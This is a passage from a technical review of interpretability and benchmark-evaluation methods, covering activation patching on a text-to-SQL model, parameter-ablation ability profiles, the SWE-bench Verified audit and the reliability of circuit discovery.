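Experiments on other tasks show the same effect. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) patched every token that differed between two requests. It treats the layer-0 results for its Qwen model as upper bounds, because patching there nearly replaces the request. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) used prompts that differed only in names and measured how strongly the model favoured the correct description. Restoring the name tokens recovered this preference until about layers 13 to 16, where information about the names moves to other tokens.

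In the SQL experiment, 89% of the passes are in layers 0 to 2. That fits this explanation, but it is weaker support than it seems. The configuration of a model derived from TinyStories-33M, a small language model hosted on Hugging Face, lists four layers. If Habibi and colleagues' models also have four, an even spread across layers would put 75% of the passes in layers 0 to 2.

The same-layer rule then adds little, because if the earliest layer gives the best recovery by construction, it does so on every prompt, and the results look consistent even if the model handles each prompt differently. Harrasse and colleagues found that patching results varied considerably between similar prompts, even when every table had three fields and every request asked for the first. They used different models and patches, so this doesn't contradict the SQL passes, but it suggests that finer-grained patching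 is unlikely to give stable results on this task.

Early layers are also an odd place for a model to choose a column or table. Harrasse and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's activations into logits as though that layer were the last. In a 24-layer model, SQL keywords such as SELECT became likely first, and table names became likely only at deeper layers. A test that finds the model using the schema in the first layers is probably just detecting the column or table name in the prompt.

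If recovery and consistency are nearly automatic, the pass rate mostly measures how often changing one schema word moves the output far enough to pass. Anyone who can read the model's logits can measure that by running the two prompts, without patching.

### What a stricter test would need

A stricter test needs a control model that should fail and does. It is unclear whether the model trained without the schema, which seems the obvious choice, should fail. Its 59% pass rate alone doesn't show whether the rules are too lenient or the model really uses a schema word when it finds one in the prompt, as language models often copy words from their context.

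A planted shortcut would give a clearer control. Researchers could train a model on tables where the requested column always comes first, then use reordered tables to check that it copies the first column name. On the original tables, changing that name would change the output, patching it back would restore the output, and the best layer would probably be the same each time. The model would pass all three rules without matching the request to the schema.

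For this control to fail, the test would also have to change the request while keeping the schema fixed. A model that matches the request to the schema should then choose a different column, while the control would choose the same one. This applies a more general recommendation by Heimersheim and Nanda. They suggest using prompts with narrow differences to explore what a component does, but a wide range of prompts that vary everything the hypothesis mentions to confirm that hypothesis. A pass or fail test is meant to confirm a mechanism, so pairs that differ in one schema word are too narrow.

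The test should also leave out patches whose result is fixed in advance, such as patches to the changed word in the earliest layers, or to the position where the model gives its answer after the last layer. *Refit the Probe* (2026) patched the answer position in a 24-layer model and got a recovery of exactly 1.000 at the final layer. It uses this result only to check that the code works, and treats the second-to-last layer as the informative one.

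Useful evidence therefore comes from intermediate layers, at positions that were the same in both prompts. *Attribution Patching* (Nanda, 2023) gives an example from GPT-2 in which changing one name changes who should receive a bag. The effect is at the changed name in the early layers and moves to the final token around layers 7 and 8. *Deneb-Vritra* found a similar shift. Restoring certain marker tokens recovered less than 5% of the effect before layer 13 and more than half by layer 16. An equivalent test for SQL would find the layer at which the schema's column name reaches the position where the model writes it, though a four-layer model has few intermediate layers to examine.

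Even this would show only where the information travels, not what the model does with it, as Nanda points out for his own example. A model that matched "date of birth" to `birthday` and one that copied the first column could both move the column name to the final position at the same layer.

The recovery threshold also matters because, as Heimersheim and Nanda warn, a patch can raise the logit difference by damaging the model. In the invented example, the model that follows the schema has a difference of −4 on the corrupted prompt. A patch that removed any preference between the two names would bring it to 0, a recovery of $4/10 = 40\%$. Checking the two logits separately would show whether the original name's logit had risen or the replacement's had only fallen.

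Copying clean activations into a corrupted run also tests only whether they are sufficient. The reverse patch, from a corrupted run into a clean one, tests whether they are necessary, and the two tests can give different results. For example, if two components work together like the cues in the constructed model B, restoring only one of them has no effect, so a test that patches in only one direction can fail a model that does read the schema.

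Running such a test on a large model would take a lot of compute, because every combination of layer, position and prompt needs its own run. Nanda's attribution patching estimates the effects of all the patches for a pair of prompts from two forward passes and one backward pass, by assuming that small changes have proportional effects. He calculates a speedup of about 30,000 times for patching every attention head at every position in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. But he found that the estimates were poor for patches to the whole residual stream. An auditor could therefore use the estimates to choose which heads to test, but would still have to run the real patches before recording a passing result.

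An easier check is to rename the columns. An auditor could give each table column names that don't occur in the training data, keep the requests the same, and count how often the queries use the new names. A dictionary learned from the 300 familiar names wouldn't help the model here. Some of the new names should be close in meaning to the request and others decoys, so that a model couldn't succeed by copying whichever column it saw first.

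## Ten language benchmarks tested by removing parameters

The SQL test checked whether a model used one word of a schema. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) study the broader question of which abilities a model needs to do well on a whole benchmark. They suspect that labels such as "maths" or "logic" often misdescribe what a benchmark measures. They remove the parameters (weights) that seem to matter most for one ability and measure how far the model's scores fall.

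### From an ability to a score

The method has five steps:

1. Define ten abilities, based on a theory of human intelligence. Seven are kinds of reasoning: analogical, commonsense and causal, deductive, inductive, quantitative, spatial and temporal. The others are contextual recall (finding a detail in a passage), long-term knowledge recall (facts that aren't in the question) and semantic relationships (how the people or things in a passage are related).
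2. Have a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, write 2,000 four-option questions for each ability.
3. Score how much each weight matters for answering one ability's questions.
4. Make a copy of the model for each ability and set the top 1.024% of its MLP weights to zero.
5. Run the original and the ten damaged copies on ten standard benchmarks.

If $L$ is the model's loss on an ability's questions, the importance of weight $\theta_j$ is

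$$I_j = \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j}\,\theta_j\right|.$$

As with the SAE features in the biography classifier, this product estimates the effect of setting the weight to zero. Each estimate is for one weight, but the ablation removes tens of millions together, so the scores are used only to choose which weights to remove.

The Ability Impact Score (AIS) then compares the loss of accuracy with how far the original model was above chance:

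$$\text{AIS} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before} - \text{chance}}.$$

Suppose a model scores 0.80 on a four-option benchmark, where guessing gives 0.25, and 0.58 after the ablation. Its AIS is $(0.80-0.58)/(0.80-0.25) = 0.40$, so it has lost 40% of its advantage over guessing. An AIS of 1 means the model has fallen to chance, and a negative AIS means it has improved.

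### The profiles of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct

The main results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. This table gives its scores on five of the ten benchmarks: GSM8K (maths word problems), LogiQA (logic puzzles), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to), and HumanEval and MBPP (writing short Python programs).

| Ability removed | GSM8K | LogiQA | WinoGrande | HumanEval | MBPP |
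|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.101 | 0.109 |
| Commonsense and causal | 0.058 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.273 | 0.122 |
| Contextual recall | 0.072 | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.149 | 0.092 |
| Deductive | 0.075 | 0.019 | 0.021 | 0.047 | 0.092 |
| Inductive | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.034 | 0.168 | 0.132 |
| Knowledge recall | 0.091 | −0.010 | 0.020 | 0.266 | 0.109 |
| Quantitative | 0.060 | −0.003 | 0.015 | 0.227 | 0.112 |
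| Semantic relationships | 0.087 | −0.007 | −0.002 | 0.328 | 0.122 |
| Spatial | 0.060 | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Temporal | 0.044 | 0.033 | −0.002 | 0.243 | 0.122 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that GSM8K depends most on knowledge recall and semantic relationships, and only moderately on quantitative reasoning. This would be surprising for a maths benchmark, and the differences behind it are small. The intact model scored 77.3%. Removing the knowledge weights lowered its score by about 7.1 points, and removing the quantitative weights lowered it by about 4.6.

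The paper's figures also differ from each other by nearly as much. In a separate comparison, it reports GSM8K accuracies of 73.5% without the contextual recall weights and 74.2% without the quantitative ones. These give scores of 0.049 and 0.040 under the paper's formula, but its main results list 0.072 and 0.060. For NQ-Open, a benchmark of factual questions, the contextual recall score is 0.33 from one set of figures and 0.09 from the other. The order of the abilities on GSM8K is therefore unreliable.

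On LogiQA, temporal and commonsense reasoning score highest, and deduction scores only 0.019. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a mismatch between the benchmark's label and its content. But no ablation removed more than about 3% of the model's advantage over guessing, so the profile mostly shows that none of the ten subsets matters much for LogiQA. On BIG-Bench Logical Deduction, another logic benchmark, deduction scores 0.068, just behind quantitative reasoning at 0.069, which fits the label better.

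The negative scores could easily be chance, though they would be the most interesting result for someone looking for shortcuts. Kim and colleagues suggest that outside knowledge leads the model to choose plausible but wrong options on LogiQA, so removing it helps. They report gains of 1 to 2 percentage points, which is more than is possible given the scores. A model can be at most 75 points above chance on a four-option test, so a score of −0.0098 is a gain of at most 0.7 points. On WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%, the gains are below 0.1 points.

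### Agreement between three models

Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. For each benchmark, they rescaled a model's ten scores so that the lowest was 0 and the highest 1, then compared models with Jensen–Shannon similarity. This treats two profiles as probability distributions $p$ and $q$ with average $m$:

$$\text{JSS} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, m)\bigr].$$

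Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another. The similarity is 1 for identical profiles and 0 for profiles with nothing in common. The similarities ranged from 0.53 to 0.89 and averaged 0.64. Because every value was above 0.5, Kim and colleagues conclude that the models have broadly consistent profiles.

But 0.5 is far too low a standard. Suppose one model's ten scores are evenly spaced and the other model has the same scores in reverse order, so that their distributions are proportional to 0, 1, …, 9 and 9, 8, …, 0. Their similarity is also 0.64 (with base-2 logarithms, which the measure needs to reach 0). Two models can therefore match the paper's average even when their rankings of which abilities matter are completely reversed.

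### Do the removed weights belong to the ability?

Even if a profile is reliable, we still need evidence that the "deductive" weights serve deduction in particular. In the first of two checks by Kim and colleagues, ten volunteers each matched 50 of the generated questions to the ten abilities. They chose the intended label 92.2% of the time overall and 74% of the time for the worst ability. This shows that people can recognise what a question is meant to test, but it doesn't show which weights the model uses to answer it.

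The second check compares removing only MLP weights with removing the top 1.024% of all weights, including those in the attention heads. Removing weights from the whole model lowered GSM8K accuracy from 77.3% to about 10% and made the model's text repetitive and incoherent. Removing only MLP weights clearly does less damage, but that damage isn't necessarily more specific. Removing the contextual recall weights hurt GSM8K slightly more than removing the quantitative ones when only MLP weights were removed, and slightly less when attention weights were included.

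The paper reports no control that removed random weights, and no figures for how much the ten subsets overlap. It also doesn't test the damaged models on the diagnostic questions, which would be the most direct check. If removing the deductive weights lowered accuracy by 30 points on deductive questions and by 3 on the other nine sets, calling them deductive would be justified. If it lowered accuracy by about 10 points on all ten, the weights would have a more general function. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a test of this kind on simpler tasks. Removing the components for facts about countries left other tasks mostly intact, while removing those for changing verb forms damaged every task.

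A later paper that shares a co-author with *Benchmark Profiling* shows what a control can add. Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, looked for coding weights in the same Llama model. They used a similar importance score, but excluded weights that also ranked highly on Wikipedia text. As a control, they removed an equal number of other weights of similar size from the same parts of the model. With a cutoff of 1%, the accuracies were:

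| Weights removed | HumanEval (code) | GSM8K (maths) | HellaSwag (commonsense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8 | 81.5 | 78.6 |
| Control | 47.0 | 62.5 | 75.8 |
| Coding | 0.0 | 13.5 | 65.6 |

The coding weights matter far more for code than the control weights do. But removing the control weights alone would give GSM8K an AIS of $(81.5-62.5)/81.5 = 0.23$, more than twice the highest GSM8K score in *Benchmark Profiling*. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Kum and colleagues also removed attention weights. Still, an AIS of 0.09 means little until someone measures the AIS from removing arbitrary MLP weights. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five random attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered GSM8K performance by 6.0% on average, with a standard deviation of 5.8. Kim and colleagues attribute losses of about this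 size to abilities. Removing the five heads that mattered most for GSM8K lowered performance by about 41%.

The coding weights also weren't specific to code. Kum and colleagues call them "code-biased rather than code-exclusive". Removing them gives GSM8K an AIS of 0.83 by the same formula, so GSM8K would look like mainly a coding test in a profile that included "coding" as an ability.

One reason is that an importance score of this kind is also high for weights that the model needs for almost everything. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, used gradients multiplied by weights to find the 1% of weights that mattered most across languages. Zeroing them in Qwen2.5-7B raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. A model this damaged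 would fail a test of any ability. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that general damage may explain part of their results, and suggest comparing ablations that harm the model's overall language ability equally.

The ablated models in *Benchmark Profiling* were much less damaged, since they still wrote fluently and kept most of their accuracy. But a mild general loss could make a benchmark appear to need many abilities. Suppose an ablation adds a 1% chance of error at every step. A one-step answer fails 1% of the time, and a 20-step answer fails $1 - 0.99^{20} = 18\%$ of the time. Code and maths would lose the most accuracy because their answers take many steps, whichever ability the researchers had tried to remove.

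MBPP fits this explanation well. Its ten scores lie between 0.092 and 0.132, which Kim and colleagues read as evidence that programming needs a broad set of skills. The scores would also be similar if removing each of the ten subsets did the same general damage. HumanEval is better evidence for specificity, because its scores range from 0.047 to 0.328. If the intact model solved 103 of the 164 problems, as it did for Kum and colleagues, the lowest score corresponds to a loss of about 5 problems and the highest to a loss of about 34. The subsets are therefore probably not interchangeable, although this doesn't show that their names are right.

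Measuring how many weights the ten subsets share would help to settle whether the profiles mainly measure a common function. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) found that the parameters linked to maths and science partly overlap within a language. Kim and colleagues expect some overlap and consider it desirable, since human abilities overlap too. But if the ten subsets share many weights, researchers should remove the shared weights alone. If this reproduced most of the losses, the profiles would mainly measure a common function. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies a similar test to circuits by removing one task's circuit and testing the model on other tasks.

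### What the diagnostic questions share

All ten diagnostic sets use four-option questions, so each subset may include weights that help the model compare options or produce the answer's letter. Six of the ten benchmarks are also multiple-choice, and removing those weights would lower their scores regardless of the ability they test. This effect probably isn't the main cause of the largest scores, which are for code, but it could matter for benchmarks such as LogiQA, where all the scores are small.

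The diagnostic questions may also contain shortcuts. In one of the paper's sample questions, Tom leaves his ice cream in the sun, and the model has to choose whether it likely melted, froze, caught fire or grew larger. A model could choose "melted" without reading about the sun. The importance scores would then be higher for weights that link ice cream with melting, and the researchers would label those weights "commonsense and causal reasoning". Kim and colleagues filtered some of the questions for obvious cues in the wording, but they don't report how well a model does when it sees only the options. That check seems necessary because a classifier that saw only hypotheses, without their premises, labelled GPT-4's more accurately than those written by crowd workers.

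At least one of the sample questions lists the wrong answer. Alice is Bob's mother, Bob is Charlie's teacher, and the model has to choose who Alice is to Charlie. The listed answer is "His grandmother", but the correct option is "Not related". This question was an example for o4-mini to follow when writing the questions on semantic relationships, the ability with the highest score on HumanEval and the second highest on GSM8K. It isn't clear how many of the 2,000 questions repeat the mistake, but any that do would favor weights that associate family words over weights that work out relationships.

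### A whole benchmark and a single answer

A profile describes a benchmark as a whole and can't show how the model reached any particular answer. If an ablation makes eight correct answers wrong and three wrong answers correct, the score shows only a net loss of five. Each of the eight new errors shows that the model needed some of the removed weights for that answer, but not what it used them for.

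In the paper's example, a GSM8K question asks how many minutes a woman has walked after five days if she works eight hours a day and walks for five minutes every hour. The intact model correctly answers 200. A damaged model converts the eight hours to 480 minutes, multiplies by five minutes *per hour*, and ends up with 12,000. This could be a failure of quantitative reasoning, of reading or of common sense, since nobody can walk for 12,000 minutes in five days. It could also be a mistake by a generally weakened model.

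For the same reason, a profile can't show whether a model used relevant information or a shortcut. None of the ten abilities is "using clues in the answer options", so the weights that do this would count towards whichever abilities had diagnostic questions with similar clues. An answer copied from a hint and one worked out from the numbers could both depend on the "quantitative" weights. Telling them apart would require changing the hint, as with Haiku's cosine problem.

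### Reading the test itself

Some of the most serious problems with a benchmark are in its questions and marking. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real open-source Python projects. The model gets the project's code and a description of a bug, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem.

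They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description, and the other 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose because a strong model had trouble with them. That 59.4% is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could legitimately pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

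OpenAI also looked for signs that models had seen the problems in training. It had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three reproduced the original fix or specific wording from the description for at least some problems. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini produced details of the fix down to the line numbers. This is strong evidence of exposure and makes OpenAI's claim that improvements increasingly reflect exposure plausible, but it doesn't show how many points exposure added to any model's score.

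OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI's page on the benchmark now labels it "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but audited that benchmark too after the best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

An ability profile wasn't designed to find either problem, and the formula shows why it would miss the flawed tests. Let $f$ be the share of problems that no model can pass, and let $A$ and $A'$ be the model's accuracy on the remaining problems before and after the ablation. Chance is zero for written code, so

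$$\text{AIS} = \frac{(1-f)A - (1-f)A'}{(1-f)A} = \frac{A-A'}{A}.$$

The flawed problems cancel out, so the profile is the same whether they make up none or half of the benchmark. Exposure might affect the profile, perhaps by raising the score for knowledge recall. But programming also requires remembering how libraries work, so a high score wouldn't show whether the model had remembered the library or the answer.

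## Whether a circuit is unique and specific to its task

A circuit describes a model more precisely than an ability profile does, because it specifies components and connections. People who describe "the circuit" for a behaviour, such as the one for actors' names in film reviews, usually assume that it is the only one and that it is specific to that behaviour. Recent experiments cast doubt on both assumptions.

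### Two algorithms that pass every test

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can single out one value for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to explanations and examines whether incompatible ones can pass the same tests used in mechanistic interpretability.

Suppose a network receives three inputs $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. The expression $a \oplus b$ equals 1 when exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is 1, and 0 otherwise. One algorithm for this task first computes $u = x_1 \oplus x_2$ and then $u \oplus x_3$. Another first computes $v = x_2 \oplus x_3$ and then $x_1 \oplus v$.

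Researchers can test each algorithm with interchange interventions, a form of activation patching in which the network's output after a swap should match what the algorithm predicts for the same swap. Suppose the network has three hidden neurons that simply copy the inputs, and a later layer that checks whether the number of 1s is odd. To test the first algorithm, treat neurons 1 and 2 together as the location of $u$. To test the second, treat neurons 2 and 3 as the location of $v$. With primes marking the copied values, the network's outputs after the two swaps are

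$$x_1' \oplus x_2' \oplus x_3 = u' \oplus x_3, \qquad x_1 \oplus x_2' \oplus x_3' = x_1 \oplus v'.$$

These are exactly what the two algorithms predict for every possible pair of inputs. Both algorithms pass perfectly, even though they differ in the intermediate step and no hidden neuron stores $u$ or $v$.

Méloux and colleagues found the same problem in trained networks small enough to check every candidate. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed $x_1 \oplus x_2$ perfectly. When they searched for circuits first, they found many that reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and each circuit had several valid interpretations. When they started from an algorithm instead, they tried only two candidate algorithms, and both matched the network perfectly under intervention, each in more than one location. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) note in *Many Circuits, One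 Mechanism* that the number of valid explanations in these experiments grew dramatically with network size.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not have to be unique if it predicts a model's behaviour or helps people control it. An auditor can also ignore some ambiguities. In the three-input example, both algorithms use $x_2$, so an auditor who only wants to know whether the network uses $x_2$ doesn't need to know which one is right. Ambiguity matters when one explanation that passes the tests includes the shortcut and another doesn't. An auditor who finds a shortcut circuit should therefore also look for an explanation that omits the shortcut and passes the same tests.

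### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for their number. Out of 200 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about 10 will look significant even when there is no real effect.

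*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), co-written by Méloux, repeats the exercise on a BERT model with random weights. The network had learned nothing, but some activations correlated with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences, and a probe predicted the sentiment with some success. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations.

The probe's success is harder to dismiss because it may not be a fluke. A random network still turns different words into different numbers, so a probe can learn which numbers go with "awful", much as a word-counting classifier would. The paper cites similar false findings for attribution maps, sparse autoencoders and circuits.

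Its remedy is to run the same analysis on networks with the same architecture but random weights and treat their results as the null hypothesis. For example, if a probe reaches 85% on the trained model and 75% on random ones, only the extra 10 points can be due to training. For probes, this test eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

The paper calls this a low bar, and it is one for detecting shortcuts, because a circuit that appears only in the trained model could still be used for the task as a whole rather than for the shortcut. A better comparison is a model trained on data in which the cue doesn't predict the label, like the second model that Bastings and colleagues trained in their experiments with planted words.

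Random networks also don't solve identifiability, which the paper considers a deeper problem. It distinguishes two causes. Sometimes the evidence is too weak to choose between explanations, and allowing only simple ones can help. In other cases, the network contains several routes that are each enough to produce the answer, like the constructed model A with its two cues, and researchers need more targeted interventions.

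### One circuit for many tasks

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani tested whether circuits are consistent across examples of a task and specific to that task. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and two sets of school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much each unit mattered and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits.

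They did this twice, once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the units ("components") and once with individual MLP neurons. They also used two methods of estimating importance, EAP-IG and RelP, which both approximate the effect of patching each unit without running every patch. Each cell gives the result for EAP-IG and then RelP:

| | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% / 78.4% | 3.9% / 4.5% |
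| Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's (points) | 0.7 / 5.4 | 29.4 / 26.8 |

The component circuits were consistent but barely specific to their tasks. With EAP-IG, removing the circuit for Boolean logic would hurt addition about as much as removing the circuit for addition. The neuron circuits were specific, but they included only a small fraction of what mattered on any one example. Li and Subramani also tried circuits made of SAE features on one model, and these behaved much like the neuron circuits.

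The circuits lack specificity partly because some of their components are large. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so removing it will probably disrupt many tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six circuits were MLP blocks. The measure can also understate specificity, because if removing either of two circuits reduces accuracy to zero, the difference is zero however unlike the circuits are. But the overlap between circuits also suggests that they lack specificity. On average, two tasks' component circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.56 under EAP-IG, meaning that 56% of the components in either circuit were in both.

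The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the *same* task had an index of only 0.23. The method therefore affected the circuit more than the task did, so a circuit found by a single method is weak evidence about which components a task needs.

### Many circuits for one task

Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and varied how common the words were. They gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a sequence of unrelated words and later the start of the same sequence, which the models had to continue by copying. The words came from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of all four. For each model and word source, the researchers searched for a circuit three times, with new words each time, which gave 75 circuits.

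They found the circuits with ACDC, which removes connections one at a time if doing so hardly changes the output. Unlike Li and Subramani, they defined a circuit by its connections as well as its components. The circuits looked specialised. In the largest model, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 for two circuits from the same band and 0.366 for two from different bands. The gap was small but statistically distinguishable from zero in all five models.

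To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers took the connections found in every band's circuits and added those found in only one band. The added connections helped with words from other bands 81% to 97% as much as with words from their own band, although they should have helped mainly with their own. Only 1% to 2% of these band-specific connections appeared in all three repeated searches. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

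Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits differ but implement the same mechanism. Their tests could have missed a real difference in mechanism, so they also built a case with a known answer. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to ignore the prompt and answer from memory after another. Direct ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components in six models, and in those models the tests found differences in both structure and function. This control is relevant to shortcuts because a text-to-SQL audit also has to distinguish copying from the prompt from recalling an answer.

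The conclusion is limited because the tests could have missed advantages of about 1 to 3 percentage points and didn't examine individual token positions or features within a component. Transfer was also uneven in the largest model, where circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits found with common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the circuits for common words.

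### Do the two studies disagree?

Li and Subramani found that circuits hardly vary across examples, while Makou and colleagues found that they vary a lot. Most of this disagreement comes from whether circuits are compared by their components or by the connections between them. Twenty components can have up to 190 connections, so two circuits can contain the same components but share few connections.

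The studies disagree more about what low overlap means. Li and Subramani treat it as a defect, because a neuron circuit that changes from one example to the next may not describe the task as a whole. Makou and colleagues would ask whether the different circuits are interchangeable, which can't be determined from overlap but could be tested by checking whether a circuit found on one example works on others. If the neurons found on one addition problem were enough to solve the others, the variation would be harmless redundancy. Makou and colleagues didn't test neurons, so whether neuron circuits are interchangeable remains an open question.

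The methods are also in dispute. Makou and colleagues report that in the models above 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the original accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%. They attribute this to EAP-IG ranking each connection separately, which can leave gaps in a circuit. That explanation doesn't apply directly to Li and Subramani, who ranked components and neurons and tested them mainly by removing them.

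According to both studies, a circuit's structure is a poor guide to its mechanism, because different circuits can perform the same task and nearly the same circuit can appear for two unrelated tasks. Finding different circuits for questions with and without a shortcut therefore doesn't by itself show that the model uses different mechanisms to answer them.

### Interventions that create the effect

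The best evidence for a mechanism is usually that changing a model's internal values produces the predicted output. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that this evidence can still mislead when researchers train the intervention. They studied distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction in the activations to swap so that the output changes as an algorithm predicts.

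Suppose an activation contains two numbers. The first, $g$, is −1 if the subject of a sentence is "man" and +1 if it is "woman". The second, $n$, determines the verb, with "is" for negative values and "are" for positive ones. Both subjects are singular, so $n = -1$ for both, and the model never uses $g$ to choose the verb. The search can describe the same activation with new coordinates,

$$z_1 = g, \qquad z_2 = n - g, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad n = z_1 + z_2.$$

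For "man", $z_1 = -1$ and $z_2 = 0$. If we replace $z_1$ with the value from "woman", $n$ becomes $1 + 0 = 1$ and the model outputs "are". For "woman", $z_2 = -2$, so replacing $z_1$ with the value from "man" gives $n = -1 - 2 = -3$ and the model outputs "is". Gender seems to control the verb only because the new coordinates tie the two numbers together.

Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They found one for this false gender rule in Pythia-1B, using a map only slightly more flexible than the rotations DAS normally uses. They also found one for the carry in two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8B, a result a researcher might well believe. Swapping the learned feature changed the tens digit just as a real carry would. But removing the two dimensions the map had found lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random pairs of dimensions.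 Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that other components might have compensated for the loss, so this is strong but not conclusive evidence that addition doesn't depend on the feature.

The same doubt applies to the few cases in which Dalton's learned swap changed a carry in Olmo, and to tests for shortcuts. Sutter and colleagues trained an intervention that used the topic of a sentence, food or entertainment, to control the sentiment a model predicted. An auditor who suspected a topic shortcut could run this experiment, get the expected result and wrongly conclude that the model uses topic to predict sentiment.

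This weakens one part of Makou and colleagues' argument, because they used a version of DAS in one of their checks that activations are interchangeable across frequency bands. Their main conclusion still holds because their transfer results don't depend on a learned map.

### Four tests and a benchmark

One reply to these problems is to use several tests, since each can mislead in a different way:

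| Test | What the researcher does | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Keeps the circuit and disrupts everything else | The test may leave in connections that aren't part of the circuit |
| Necessity | Removes the circuit | The circuit may be one that every task needs |
| Interchange | Swaps an internal value between two runs | A learned swap may link unrelated directions |
| Specificity | Compares the damage to this task with the damage to others | If accuracy falls to zero everywhere, real differences disappear |

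Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, even if the search selected only one of those connections. Makou and colleagues found that including the extra connections raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

As with the ability profiles, necessity needs a control. Li and Subramani removed an equal number of random components of the same types and calculated

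$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the control} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the full model}}.$$

If a model scores 90%, but 80% when random components are removed and 35% when the circuit is removed, the circuit's necessity is $(80-35)/90 = 0.5$. By this measure, most of the component circuits mattered, but those for Boolean logic hardly did, even though the same components kept recurring.

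The control also has to be one that could plausibly perform well. All 75 of Makou and colleagues' circuits beat 100 random sets of connections, but those sets were easy to beat because they didn't have to form a path through the model. The result is therefore little evidence about whether another well-connected circuit would do as well.

A shared benchmark could at least show which methods find better circuits. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is one, with four tasks and five models. One track scores circuits, and the other scores methods for locating a variable, such as the carry in addition. Attribution and mask-optimisation methods did best on circuits. DAS did best on variables, where SAE features did no better than plain neurons, which adds to earlier doubts about SAEs.

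*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition on this benchmark. The circuit score is the area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so a method can't win by returning most of the model. Combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions each improved the results. Both improvements fit the finding that much of the variation between searches is noise.

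The other track scores a method by whether intervening on the variable it locates changes the output as expected. Parasite features also pass this test, so progress on this track is harder to interpret. Non-linear methods improved scores substantially in the competition. They may have found variables that simpler methods missed, but Sutter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, with no limits on the map, researchers can align any network with any algorithm. A higher score could therefore mean a better method or just a more flexible one. Removing the located variable and checking whether the model still does the task would help distinguish these.

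### Interpretation as a form of evaluation

Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability could become a form of evaluation in its own right if its claims meet three conditions. A claim must be falsifiable, so that some test could prove it wrong. It must be reproducible, with the same mechanism appearing across runs and outside the original data. And it must be predictive, stating in advance what the model will do under new conditions. Their ratings are:

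| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottlenecks | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

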